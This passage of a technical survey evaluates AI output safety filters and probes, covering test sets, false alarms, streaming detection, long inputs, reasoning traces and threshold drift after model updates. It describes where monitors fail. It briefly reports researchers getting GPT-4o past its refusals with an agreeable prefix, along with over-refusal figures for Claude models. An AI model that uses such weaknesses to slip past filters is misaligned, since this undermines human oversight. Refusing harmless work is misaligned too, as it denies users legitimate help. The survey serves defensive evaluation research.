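Kang and colleagues don't report separate results for model responses, so GuardSet-X is only indirect evidence about output filters. Nandwana and colleagues released a test set for Roblox that pairs prompts with responses. It covers unusual harms such as soliciting donations and directing users to other platforms, and at least two of three policy experts had to agree on each label. It has 2,872 items, but eight of its 22 kinds of violation have eight items or fewer, and one has a single item. It can therefore be used to test a filter on Roblox's policy as a whole, but not on the rarer violations.

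### False alarms on harmless chemistry

Filters can also block experts' ordinary work by misclassifying it as harmful. Sharma and colleagues measured this in January 2025 for a pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for outputs, trained to block information about chemical weapons. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of school and university exam questions, and 26.05% on the much harder chemistry questions from GPQA.

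The classifiers increased refusals on a sample of Claude.ai conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. But on 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, the generator refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets of questions at equal robustness to jailbreaks, which supports this explanation. But advanced questions may also be closer to the forbidden content, since they involve more synthesis and purification than school chemistry.

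It is unclear how far this has improved. In their main text on the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues report the low flag rate on live traffic but no rate for either set of exam questions. They do mention that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Few users ask graduate-level chemistry questions, so the overall rate could fall a lot without much improvement for chemists.

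More recent figures combine the filter's decisions with the generator's. Anthropic's release documents for Claude Fable 5 give an average of under 5% of sessions, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). That study found much higher refusal rates on routine medical questions, including anatomy questions like those in medical school exams. The researchers could see only the model's replies, so they couldn't tell whether the biology classifier was responsible.

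*BioFirewall* (2026) has the same limitation. When the researchers asked Claude models to screen biological sequences, Sonnet 5 refused to screen 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, respectively. So two systems that refuse similar shares of dangerous material can differ nearly sixfold in how often they refuse harmless material. To attribute such a difference to the filter, a tester needs a log of which component stopped each answer.

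### Harmless text that looks harmful

Exam questions are harmless by construction, but most don't resemble attacks. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that do, and 200 harmful prompts that resemble the harmless ones. For example, it includes a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. A filter that relies on the word "kill" would give both the same label and misclassify one of them.

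These are contrast pairs, in which a small change in wording changes the correct label. The filter's decision should change too, so a low flip rate is a bad result. A better measure is the share of pairs in which the filter classifies both items correctly. A filter that blocks everything or passes everything scores zero on this measure.

XSTest contains no responses, as Nandwana and colleagues point out. The larger collections OR-Bench and FalseReject also consist of prompts. Researchers generally use all three to test whether a generator refuses too much. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), for instance, uses other language models to sort a generator's replies into refusals and compliance. A good result on such a set is weak evidence about an output filter. For example, the 0.00% over-refusal rate that *IndicGuard* reports on XSTest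 concerns harmless inputs.

XSTest-Response adds models' answers to XSTest's prompts and labels the answers for harm. The labels need to cover harm rather than refusal, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. Even refusal is sometimes hard to judge. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three authors labelled models' responses to all 450 XSTest prompts, and WildGuard's refusal labels matched the majority label for 89.5% of the responses. The annotators disagreed mostly on partial answers.

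The false alarms of a response filter have several causes, and Lenin and colleagues distinguish three:

- A boundary false alarm is on a legitimate answer close to the limit of the policy, such as an explanation of how to defend against a type of cyber-attack.
- A baseline false alarm is on an ordinary answer with an incidental feature, such as "coke" meaning the drink.
- A prompt-driven false alarm is on a safe answer to a suspicious prompt. The filter fires at or near the first word, before the answer has any real content.

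Look-alike prompts like those in XSTest mainly test for the second kind. Testing for the third requires a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. The first version of the filter got only 13.9% of these pairs right. Training it further on such answers, then averaging the weights of the old and new versions, reduced false alarms on six public benchmarks by 38%.

Sharma and colleagues tuned their filter on look-alikes from OR-Bench, setting the thresholds so that the classifiers added at most 5 percentage points of false alarms. A low false-alarm rate on OR-Bench would therefore show only that the tuning worked.

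### Marks of the model that wrote the test

Language models wrote many of the items in these tests, and the harmful items often came from different models than the harmless ones. A filter can then classify an item correctly by recognising which model wrote it.

In ExpGuard, Mistral-7B wrote the answers that comply with harmful prompts, and Gemma 3 wrote the refusals. Choi and colleagues chose Mistral because older models comply more readily. A filter that could tell the two models' styles apart could therefore label responses to harmful prompts correctly without using their content. The same models also wrote responses for ExpGuard's training data, so ExpGuard, unlike WildGuard, could have learned this shortcut. This could explain why removing the specialised data hardly affected ExpGuard's score on responses. Refusals are also easy to recognise in any subject, which could be a simpler explanation.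 The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The prompts have a similar weakness. GPT-4o wrote the harmful ones on request, while the harmless ones are Wikipedia articles converted into instructions, so the two groups may differ in tone and sentence structure as well as in intent.

Using several models to generate the answers helps only partly. Lenin and colleagues did this so that their filter wouldn't learn the style of any single model. But the refusals and partial answers came from models with normal safety training, and the harmful answers came from models with less of it. The filter could still learn to predict the label from any trait common to the less restricted models.

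A tester can check for such marks by training a simple classifier to identify which model wrote each item, much as Napoli and Borin trained one to tell phone datasets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the tester can then check whether the filter still separates harmful from harmless items written by the same model. That requires each model to write both kinds, and a well-aligned model may refuse to write the harmful ones. GPT-4o typically refused until Choi and colleagues put an agreeable phrase at the start of their instructions.

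Cleaning synthetic data also makes a test easier. Choi and colleagues discarded the 4.8% of specialised items on which no two labelling models chose the same category, and then any item whose label contradicted the purpose it was written for. This removes many wrong labels but also ambiguous cases, which are probably the hardest for a filter. They acknowledge that synthetic questions may not capture the variety of real users' questions. A few hundred real questions from a bank's customers, with answers labelled by people who know banking, would be a useful check on the thousands of synthetic ones.

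## Test sets for long, unfinished and newly generated outputs

Most of the test items described so far are short, finished texts, often from models several years old. A deployed filter must also classify very long outputs, unfinished answers, and text from models released after the filter was trained.

### Long inputs

Google DeepMind's study of probes against cyber-attack misuse contains the most detailed test of length. It covers only prompts, so it is indirect evidence about output filters. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and single or multi-turn conversations, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on nine sets:

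- Four harmless sets contain ordinary short prompts, security questions that resemble attacks, long conversations about security that never turn malicious, and very long coding prompts.
- Five harmful sets contain short attack requests, conversations that escalate into attacks, very long prompts with an attack request inside, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

Each very long prompt combines a short request with code from several GitHub repositories. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the attack request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

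The probes score every token and differ mainly in how they combine the scores. A mean probe averages them all. An attention probe also averages them, but with learned weights. A MultiMax probe takes the highest score from each of several scoring functions, called heads, and adds them up. The probe that the team selected for further work takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

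S = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here sⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its learned weight. The team set each probe's threshold using only short prompts, so the results also show whether that threshold still works on long ones.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
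| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean probe fails because the code dilutes the attack. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack request each score 20 and 900,000 tokens of code each score −1. The average is −0.998, almost the same as for the code alone, while the highest ten-token window scores 20. But if a probe uses the highest score, one misleading passage can get a harmless prompt blocked, and a million-token prompt has about a million places where one could occur. That probably explains why one MultiMax probe blocked 82% of such prompts.

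An overall score can hide such a failure. Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates into a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The attention probe misses nearly nine in ten long attacks, yet its weighted error is 3.53%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe.

The selected probe's 3.0% may be slightly optimistic, because the team chose that probe after comparing the designs on the test sets. The long attacks differ from the short ones in their requests and added code as well as their length. A tester could isolate the effect of length by testing the same request alone and then at several positions in different kinds of padding, and reporting the flip rate for each position.

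Where the harm appears matters as much as length, as a second test illustrates. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines kNNGuard, a filter that needs no training. The filter stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts and compares each new prompt with its nearest neighbours among them, once using a language model's activations at the last token and once using embeddings from a small text encoder.

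When the stored prompts had at most 256 tokens, the activation part's AUROC on harmful content fell from 0.742 on equally short prompts to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. These are averages over two language models. With both parts together, the AUROC fell only from 0.778 to 0.721, because the encoder cuts off everything after the first 256 tokens and so always compares short texts.

Truncating the text had little effect here because the harmful content ran through the whole prompt. Running the encoder on only the first, middle or last 256 tokens gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83 for one of the models. In Google's test, an attack request at the end of the code would never have reached the same encoder. A test set of long texts therefore needs both items with harmful content in one place and items with it throughout.

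Ronchetti raised the activation part's AUROC on long prompts to 0.722 by adding long examples to the stored prompts. Scoring the text at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828.

The audit also tested whether kNNGuard could detect answers that a source passage does not support, which is closer to an output filter's job. The activation part's AUROC fell from 0.994 on short items to 0.556 on long ones. Differences between datasets may have contributed to the drop along with length, because the stored short examples all came from one of the benchmark's six datasets and the long test items probably came mostly from the others.

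### What label an unfinished answer should have

A filter that runs during generation classifies prefixes of an answer. For an answer with tokens s₁ to sₙ, the first input is s₁, the second is s₁s₂, and so on. A filter trained on finished answers has not been trained on labelled prefixes. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) argues that these filters stop harmful answers late because they classify answers more accurately when the answers are more complete.

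To test a filter on prefixes, the tester needs a label for each one, and researchers have used different rules. Take an invented answer to a request for help getting into a neighbour's email account:

| Text so far | Label of the whole answer | Harm already present | Harm likely to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, I can help with that." | Harmful | Harmless | Probably harmful |
| The same, plus a remark that many people reuse passwords | Harmful | Harmless | Probably harmful |
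| The same, plus instructions for getting the neighbour's password | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

Copying a harmful answer's label to every part of it takes the least work, but it labels the polite opening as harmful. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, note that usually only some of the tokens in a harmful answer carry the harm, so their filter treats the answer as a bag of tokens with one label and learns which tokens matter. *Kelp* (2025) also trains a streaming filter with only whole-answer labels, and reports a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most of the public datasets it uses. Those F1 scores measure whether the filter classifies an answer correctly, so a filter could score well while stopping much too early or too late.

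Marking where harm begins gives more precise labels but takes more work. *From Judgment to Interference* provides 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for each token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) builds on the forecasting rule, with a filter that tries to predict harm before it appears.

Alibaba's Qwen team combined two of these rules to label training data for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. For each harmful answer, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes these steps:

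1. Cut the answer after token i.
2. Have several language models write continuations of that prefix.
3. Have the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard judge each completed answer, and mark the prefix if at least 85% are unsafe or controversial.
4. Ask a larger language model whether the prefix is unsafe as it stands, without guessing what comes next.
5. Find the first token at which both checks say unsafe, and label that token and everything after it as harmful.

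With 20 continuations, for example, at least 17 would have to be unsafe or controversial. The fourth step is needed because models may harmfully continue almost any opening to a harmful request, even one that reveals nothing. The Qwen team chose the 85% limit because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot. The ordinary version of Qwen3Guard supplies part of the labels, and the streaming version can learn the ordinary version's mistakes, so a test needs labels from people or from an unrelated model.

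### How late the filter stops an answer

Once people have marked where harm begins, the tester can measure the delay:

delay = first token at which the filter blocks − first harmful token

If the harm begins at token 40 and the filter blocks at token 52, the delay is 12 tokens. A negative delay means the filter blocked before any harm appeared. The tester should also report the share of harmful answers that the filter never blocks, since these have no delay and are left out of the average.

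People often disagree about the exact token where an answer becomes unsafe, so the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence instead. After removing answers on which the annotators disagreed, they had 813 ordinary answers and 569 that also included the model's reasoning. In nearly 86% of the ordinary answers, the first token that Qwen3Guard flagged was in the marked sentence. For answers with reasoning, the report uses a looser criterion, detection within 128 tokens, which Qwen3Guard met in about 66.8% of cases. The difference between the two percentages therefore does not measure how much harder reasoning is to check. Removing the disputed answers probably made both sets easier.

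*NExT-Guard* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the same filter. Its annotators marked the first token with explicitly harmful content in each of 300 responses, which were chosen because the harm in them was easy to locate. The 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard and a filter from *From Judgment to Interference* both tended to block before that token. *NExT-Guard* attributes the early blocking to overreaction to keywords and presents its own filter as better timed.

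The two findings may be compatible, since a filter can block before the first explicitly harmful token but still within the right sentence. An early block could also be a correct prediction, because all 300 responses were harmful. To distinguish correct predictions from the prompt-driven false alarms that Lenin and colleagues describe, the tester needs harmless responses to the same kinds of prompt.

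Scoring every token also gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token of a harmless 1,000-token answer had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the filter would wrongly block 63% of these answers. Qwen3Guard blocks only after two flagged tokens in a row, which would reduce this share to about 0.1%. In practice, neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the rule must help less than that. Tests of a streaming filter should therefore report its false-positive rate as the share of harmless answers that it blocks at any point, along with the lengths of those answers.

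Qwen3Guard's streaming filter is somewhat less accurate than its ordinary one. On seven sets of English responses, the 8B streaming filter had an average F1 of 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for the ordinary 8B filter. For both filters, the Qwen team used whichever treatment of the "controversial" label gave the better score on each set. This oracle selection makes both averages somewhat too high.

An operator can avoid showing harmful text by holding back each piece until the filter has checked it, but this adds delay. *SentGuard* (2026) measured the delay for answers of 16 pieces of about ten tokens each, with a filter that takes 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the generator for every check added 576 milliseconds. Letting it write the next piece during the check added only 36 milliseconds, at speeds of 20 to 160 tokens per second. Above about 280 tokens per second, the generator would finish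 each piece before the filter had checked the previous one, and delays would build up.

### Outputs from newer generators

Generators change faster than public test sets. BeaverTails, still a common test of response filters, contains answers from Alpaca-7B. To find out whether a filter handles a newer generator, a tester can give the same prompts to an older generator and to one released after the filter's training data were collected, then have the same people label both sets of answers. The labellers should not know which generator produced each answer, and the tester should report recall and the false-positive rate for each generator at the same threshold.

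A newer generator may refuse nearly all the harmful prompts, leaving few harmful answers to test on. *TRACE* addresses this by using two unmodified models, Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma 4 model, and a version of each edited to suppress refusals. Changing the generator creates a further problem for a probe, because the probe's input changes too.

*TRACE* has 5,000 sets, each containing a prompt, a reasoning trace (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering) and a final answer. The table gives the F1 of several filters on final answers from each family of generators.

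| Filter | Year | Qwen3 answers | Gemma 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 31.1% | 40.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2024 | 62.0% | 51.2% |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| NemotronGuard | 2025 | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 2026 | 86.7% | 85.0% |

Changing the generator shifted F1 by about ten points for two of the older filters and by less than two points for several others. Sensitivity to the generator did not consistently decrease in newer filters. Llama Guard 3 was as steady as the newer YuFeng-XGuard, and NemotronGuard, also newer, varied by five points. F1 also depends on the share of harmful answers, which may differ between the two generator families. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2, which flag a lot of harmless text, both scored higher on Qwen3 answers, as would be expected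 if more of those answers were harmful. Measuring false-positive rates and recall separately for each generator would show whether the filters themselves performed differently.

The newer filters may also have an advantage on Qwen3 answers that is unrelated to generalisation, because Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard are built on Qwen3 models and Qwen3Guard's training data include outputs from the Qwen3 series. Their similar scores on Gemma 4 answers are better evidence that they can handle an unfamiliar generator.

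### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can contain harmful content that the final answer doesn't. In one example from *TRACE*, a model describes ways to hide a can of mace from airport security in its trace, then refuses to help in its answer. If users can read the trace, a filter has to check it too.

In *TRACE*, 18 filters averaged an F1 of 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on traces. About 45% of the answers and 45% of the traces are unsafe, so the two scores are roughly comparable. Both are low, since a filter that blocked every trace would get 63.0%. The best filter, YuFeng-XGuard 8B, missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and blocked 15.8% of safe ones. That false-positive rate would be far too high for most services. Three language models labelled the items by majority vote, and people labelled only those for which the models gave no verifiable evidence.

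Some *TRACE* prompts hide the request in a code such as Base64. On the traces for these prompts, both sizes of ShieldGemma had the best F1, 55.5%. The two sizes also have identical scores for prompts and answers, in English and in Chinese, so both probably flagged everything. Two versions of Qwen3Guard scored zero.

The Qwen team built another test by giving prompts from BeaverTails to reasoning models and having people label the traces and answers. Comparing a filter's F1 on this set with its F1 on BeaverTails gives a rough idea of the effect of newer generators.

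| Filter | BeaverTails | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.6% | 59.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 86.6% | 84.0% |

WildGuard lost 13 points, while Llama Guard 3 gained four. The labellers, the format and probably the share of harmful items changed along with the generator, so no single cause explains these differences. Qwen3Guard's training data also included outputs from several reasoning models, so the second column is a more familiar test for it than for WildGuard.

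A filter's accuracy can also depend on how much of a trace it has processed. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trained classifiers on how a probe's scores change over a trace. The classifiers predicted errors in mathematics almost as well from the first 5% of the tokens as from the whole trace, but they gradually became better at detecting harm as they processed more tokens. Testing only on complete traces would therefore overstate how well such a classifier detects harm early in the reasoning.

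A classifier of reasoning traces can fail badly when several things change at once, as happened in a public competition in 2026. Entrants received a query, a reasoning trace and a final answer, and had to decide whether the reasoning was safe (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026). The queries were harmful requests, jailbreaks or harmless questions with risky words. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports results for four approaches that did well or moderately well on validation data but much worse on the test. The scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 for safe and unsafe traces.

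| Approach | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Word statistics with logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Rule that looks for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

On a balanced test set, guessing at random would give about 0.5. The training traces were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in one language, while the test traces were about 20 to 30 times shorter, averaging 424 characters, and came in more than 15 languages. The published scores don't separate the effect of length from the effect of language. (Condrey also describes a change from mathematics to business and other subjects, but in a separate task on identifying who wrote a solution.) Cutting some of the training traces to about 424 characters, without translating them, would have shown the effect of length alone.

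Condrey calls this a "validation illusion" and states that the approach with the best validation score had the lowest test score. But in his own figures that approach, XLM-RoBERTa, scored higher on the test than two others. The two best approaches on validation were also the two best on the test, in reverse order. Validation scores therefore helped somewhat in choosing an approach, but were almost no help in predicting how well it would work.

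Condrey's final entry scored 0.66 and placed third of seven, while the winner scored 0.75. Much of his improvement came from asking a language model whether the query was harmful and searching the trace for refusals in 22 languages. This method does not interpret the reasoning, so it misses harm that appears only there. It would also block a safe answer to a harmful query if the answer contained no recognisable refusal.

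### Generated images

Image filters faced a similar problem with AI-generated pictures. UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues published in 2024, contains about 10,000 photographs and generated images, labelled as safe or unsafe in 11 categories of harm. Filters trained only on photographs tended to do worse on the generated images, which differ in quality, style and layout. The team then built a filter that did better, particularly on generated images.

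Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because both the filters and the image generators are old. Google's ShieldGemma 2, released in 2025, is meant for both photographs and generated images, so comparing the two no longer tests such a filter on an unfamiliar kind of input. A more useful test would use harmful and harmless pictures from a single image generator that came out after the filter was trained.

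## How error rates move after a model update or a change in traffic

A filter's published results can become outdated even if nobody changes the filter. A probe receives different activations after a company updates the generator, and any filter receives different text when users start asking about other subjects. At the same threshold, the operating point (the false-positive rate and recall) can then change substantially while AUROC hardly changes.

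### Why AUROC can miss the change

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but the operating point also depends on their values. Suppose a filter's scores for harmless items follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then blocks 1% of harmless items. If the scores for harmful items follow the same curve centred on 3, the filter catches 75% of them.

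If an update raises every score by 0.5, each harmful item still ranks above the same harmless items, so AUROC is unchanged. But the threshold is now only 1.83 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and the filter blocks 3.4% of harmless items.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Raised by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
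| Lowered by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 0.983 |
| Multiplied by 1.25 | 3.1% | 87% | 0.983 |

Annoyed users would probably alert an operator to a rise in scores. A fall is harder to notice, because complaints drop along with recall.

### Probes and thresholds frozen across 16 updates

Shire and Kim, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens with real models. They trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with its successor without changing the probes or thresholds.

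The 16 updates involved public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Seven started from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and six of those went to that model's instruction-tuned version. The other nine were later releases or training steps, mostly from one chat model to the next. Shire and Kim also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than 90% in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in that test and changed by no more than that in any other. The table shows seven of the tests.

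| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% to 89.8% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% to 42.7% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
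| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.1 | 83.1% to 83.5% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

(Each ratio is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so Mistral's 17.4 is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

Recall rose in all ten tests where the false-positive rate at least doubled, as it does in the invented example when every score goes up. The last row is the dangerous case because the probe lost half its recall while AUROC fell by less than half a point.

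In some cases, error rates rose most on harmless prompts that look dangerous. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts flagged by a probe at a middle layer of Mistral-7B rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

These counts are a poor guide to how often updates cause trouble in general. Eight of the nine tests in the first group went wrong by this measure, compared with three of nine in the second, but the groups differ in several ways. In the first, the instruction-tuned models received raw text without the chat format they expect, and no written rule survives for how Shire and Kim chose the updates. In the second, the results depended on which activations the probe used. When the probe used only the last position of the formatted prompt instead of an average over the user's message, two more updates at least halved the false-positive rate and none doubled it. This variant also reselected the layer, which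 may explain part of the difference. The tests do show that AUROC can stay stable while the operating point shifts.

AUROC alone doesn't show how often a probe will err at a given threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes trained on four base models to two successors of each. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and Tsatsos concludes that such probes can be reused. But at their default threshold, which was not calibrated to a target false-positive rate, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones. The threshold therefore still needs checking, even though the probe's ranking of prompts may be reusable.

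Both studies tested only probes, and only on prompts. A separate filter that reads text gives the same text the same score whichever model generated it, so changing the generator moves the filter's operating point only if the new generator produces different text.

### Estimating the new false-positive rate

A deployer who has kept the harmless prompts that set the threshold can run them through the updated model and score them again. No new labels are needed. Shire and Kim estimate the change in the false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of these scores, treating them as normally distributed:

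ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. If the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, a threshold of 2.33 that blocked 1% of harmless prompts before the update now blocks an estimated 4.8%. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

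Explaining a change in the false-positive rate requires the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Shifting and stretching the old scores to match the new mean and spread reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases from the second group of updates. Shifting alone did so in 73.0%. Among the 22 cases where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, shifting and stretching reproduced the change in 77.3%, and shifting alone in 40.9%. These results explain changes but don't forecast them, because the mean and spread came from the same prompts as the rate.

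The estimate has to work on prompts that weren't used to make it. Shire and Kim tested this on 156 cases, made by repeating the first group's nine tests at many layers of each model. They call a case damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
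| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC check, which flags a probe if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, missed nearly every case it should have flagged. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold did about as well as the estimate, so the estimate adds little for a deployer who has enough prompts. It may be steadier with a small set because it uses every score, whereas a count at a 1% rate on 1,000 prompts depends on about ten of them. The 156 cases come from only nine tests, so small differences between the checks mean little.

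### Resetting the threshold

To restore the false-positive rate, the deployer keeps the same probe but recalculates the threshold from the new scores of the stored harmless prompts. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

A single reset is less exact than these averages over many splits. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless examples needed to measure a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence:

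n ≈ 4 / (r² p)

| Target rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

With the 1,000 prompts that Shire and Kim used, the relative error at a 1% target is about 63%, so one reset could leave the true rate between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%. A filter with a 0.1% target, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, needs ten times as many stored examples for the same precision.

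Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, goes further and converts the whole range of scores at each release. After conversion, a score of 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%, so other software can keep its thresholds when the model changes. On held-out credit-card transactions, the actual rates were 1.023%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%, the last based on just 13 false alarms. The test used a single fraud detector and no model update, so it shows that the conversion is accurate on similar data but not how well it works across releases of a text filter.

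Operators can also set the new threshold using live traffic instead of stored prompts, choosing it so that the filter flags the same share of traffic as before. This works only if the share of harmful traffic stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, recall in the seven tests on one dataset fell from 37% to 42% before the update to between 20.5% and 22.9% with this method. With 25% harmful traffic, recall was 5% or less. The extra harmful prompts had high scores, which pushed the threshold up.

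### When the traffic changes and nobody can label it

Stored prompts can reveal the effect of a new model, but they contain no trace of what users have started to ask since. The share of live traffic that the filter blocks is easy to watch, but hard to interpret:

share blocked = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × recall

A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% and recall of 75% blocks 1.07% of traffic when one item in 1,000 is harmful. If the blocked share rises to 2%, the false-positive rate may have risen to 1.9%, or harmful items may have become more than 13 times as common. Someone has to review a sample of the blocked items to find out which.

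Some companies promise their customers that no employee will read their data, so nobody can look. At Microsoft, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried to estimate the errors of a guardrail in this situation. They treat it as a black box that reveals only its decisions. The method has three steps:

1. Run the guardrail on labelled public datasets and record whether each decision was correct.
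2. Train a second model to predict from a text and the guardrail's decision whether that decision is correct, or give a large language model ten solved examples.
3. Apply the second model to the unlabelled traffic.

If x is the text, ŷ the guardrail's decision and y the correct label, the second model estimates

c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

This assumes that software is allowed to read the traffic even though people are not, that the public labels follow the operator's definition of harm, and that what the second model learns from public data carries over to the traffic. To test the last assumption, Faulkner and colleagues held out each of 13 datasets in turn. The table compares the second model's accuracy in judging the guardrail's decisions with the accuracy of always trusting the guardrail.

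| Guardrail | Always trust it | GPT-5.4 with examples | Fine-tuned Phi-4 | Small network on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% | 70.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 70.3% |

The GPT-5.4 column is slightly optimistic because it shows the best of three prompting methods, chosen using these same results. The results behind the average also vary a lot. For Qwen3Guard, the best version improved on always trusting the guardrail in only six of the 13 datasets. On average, it identified 61% of the guardrail's wrong decisions, but 43% of the decisions it flagged as wrong were right.

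The guardrail labels text as either harmful or harmless, so judging whether its label is correct amounts to classifying the text again. Part of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better classifier than the three guardrails. A comparison with GPT-5.4 as the filter would show whether knowing how a guardrail tends to behave contributes to the gain.

The held-out datasets were also not entirely new. They included AdvBench and HarmBench, which Fomin found to be close together in a language model's activations, and two versions of the prompt-injection set BIPIA. All 13 datasets contain model inputs, so the results are indirect evidence about output filters.

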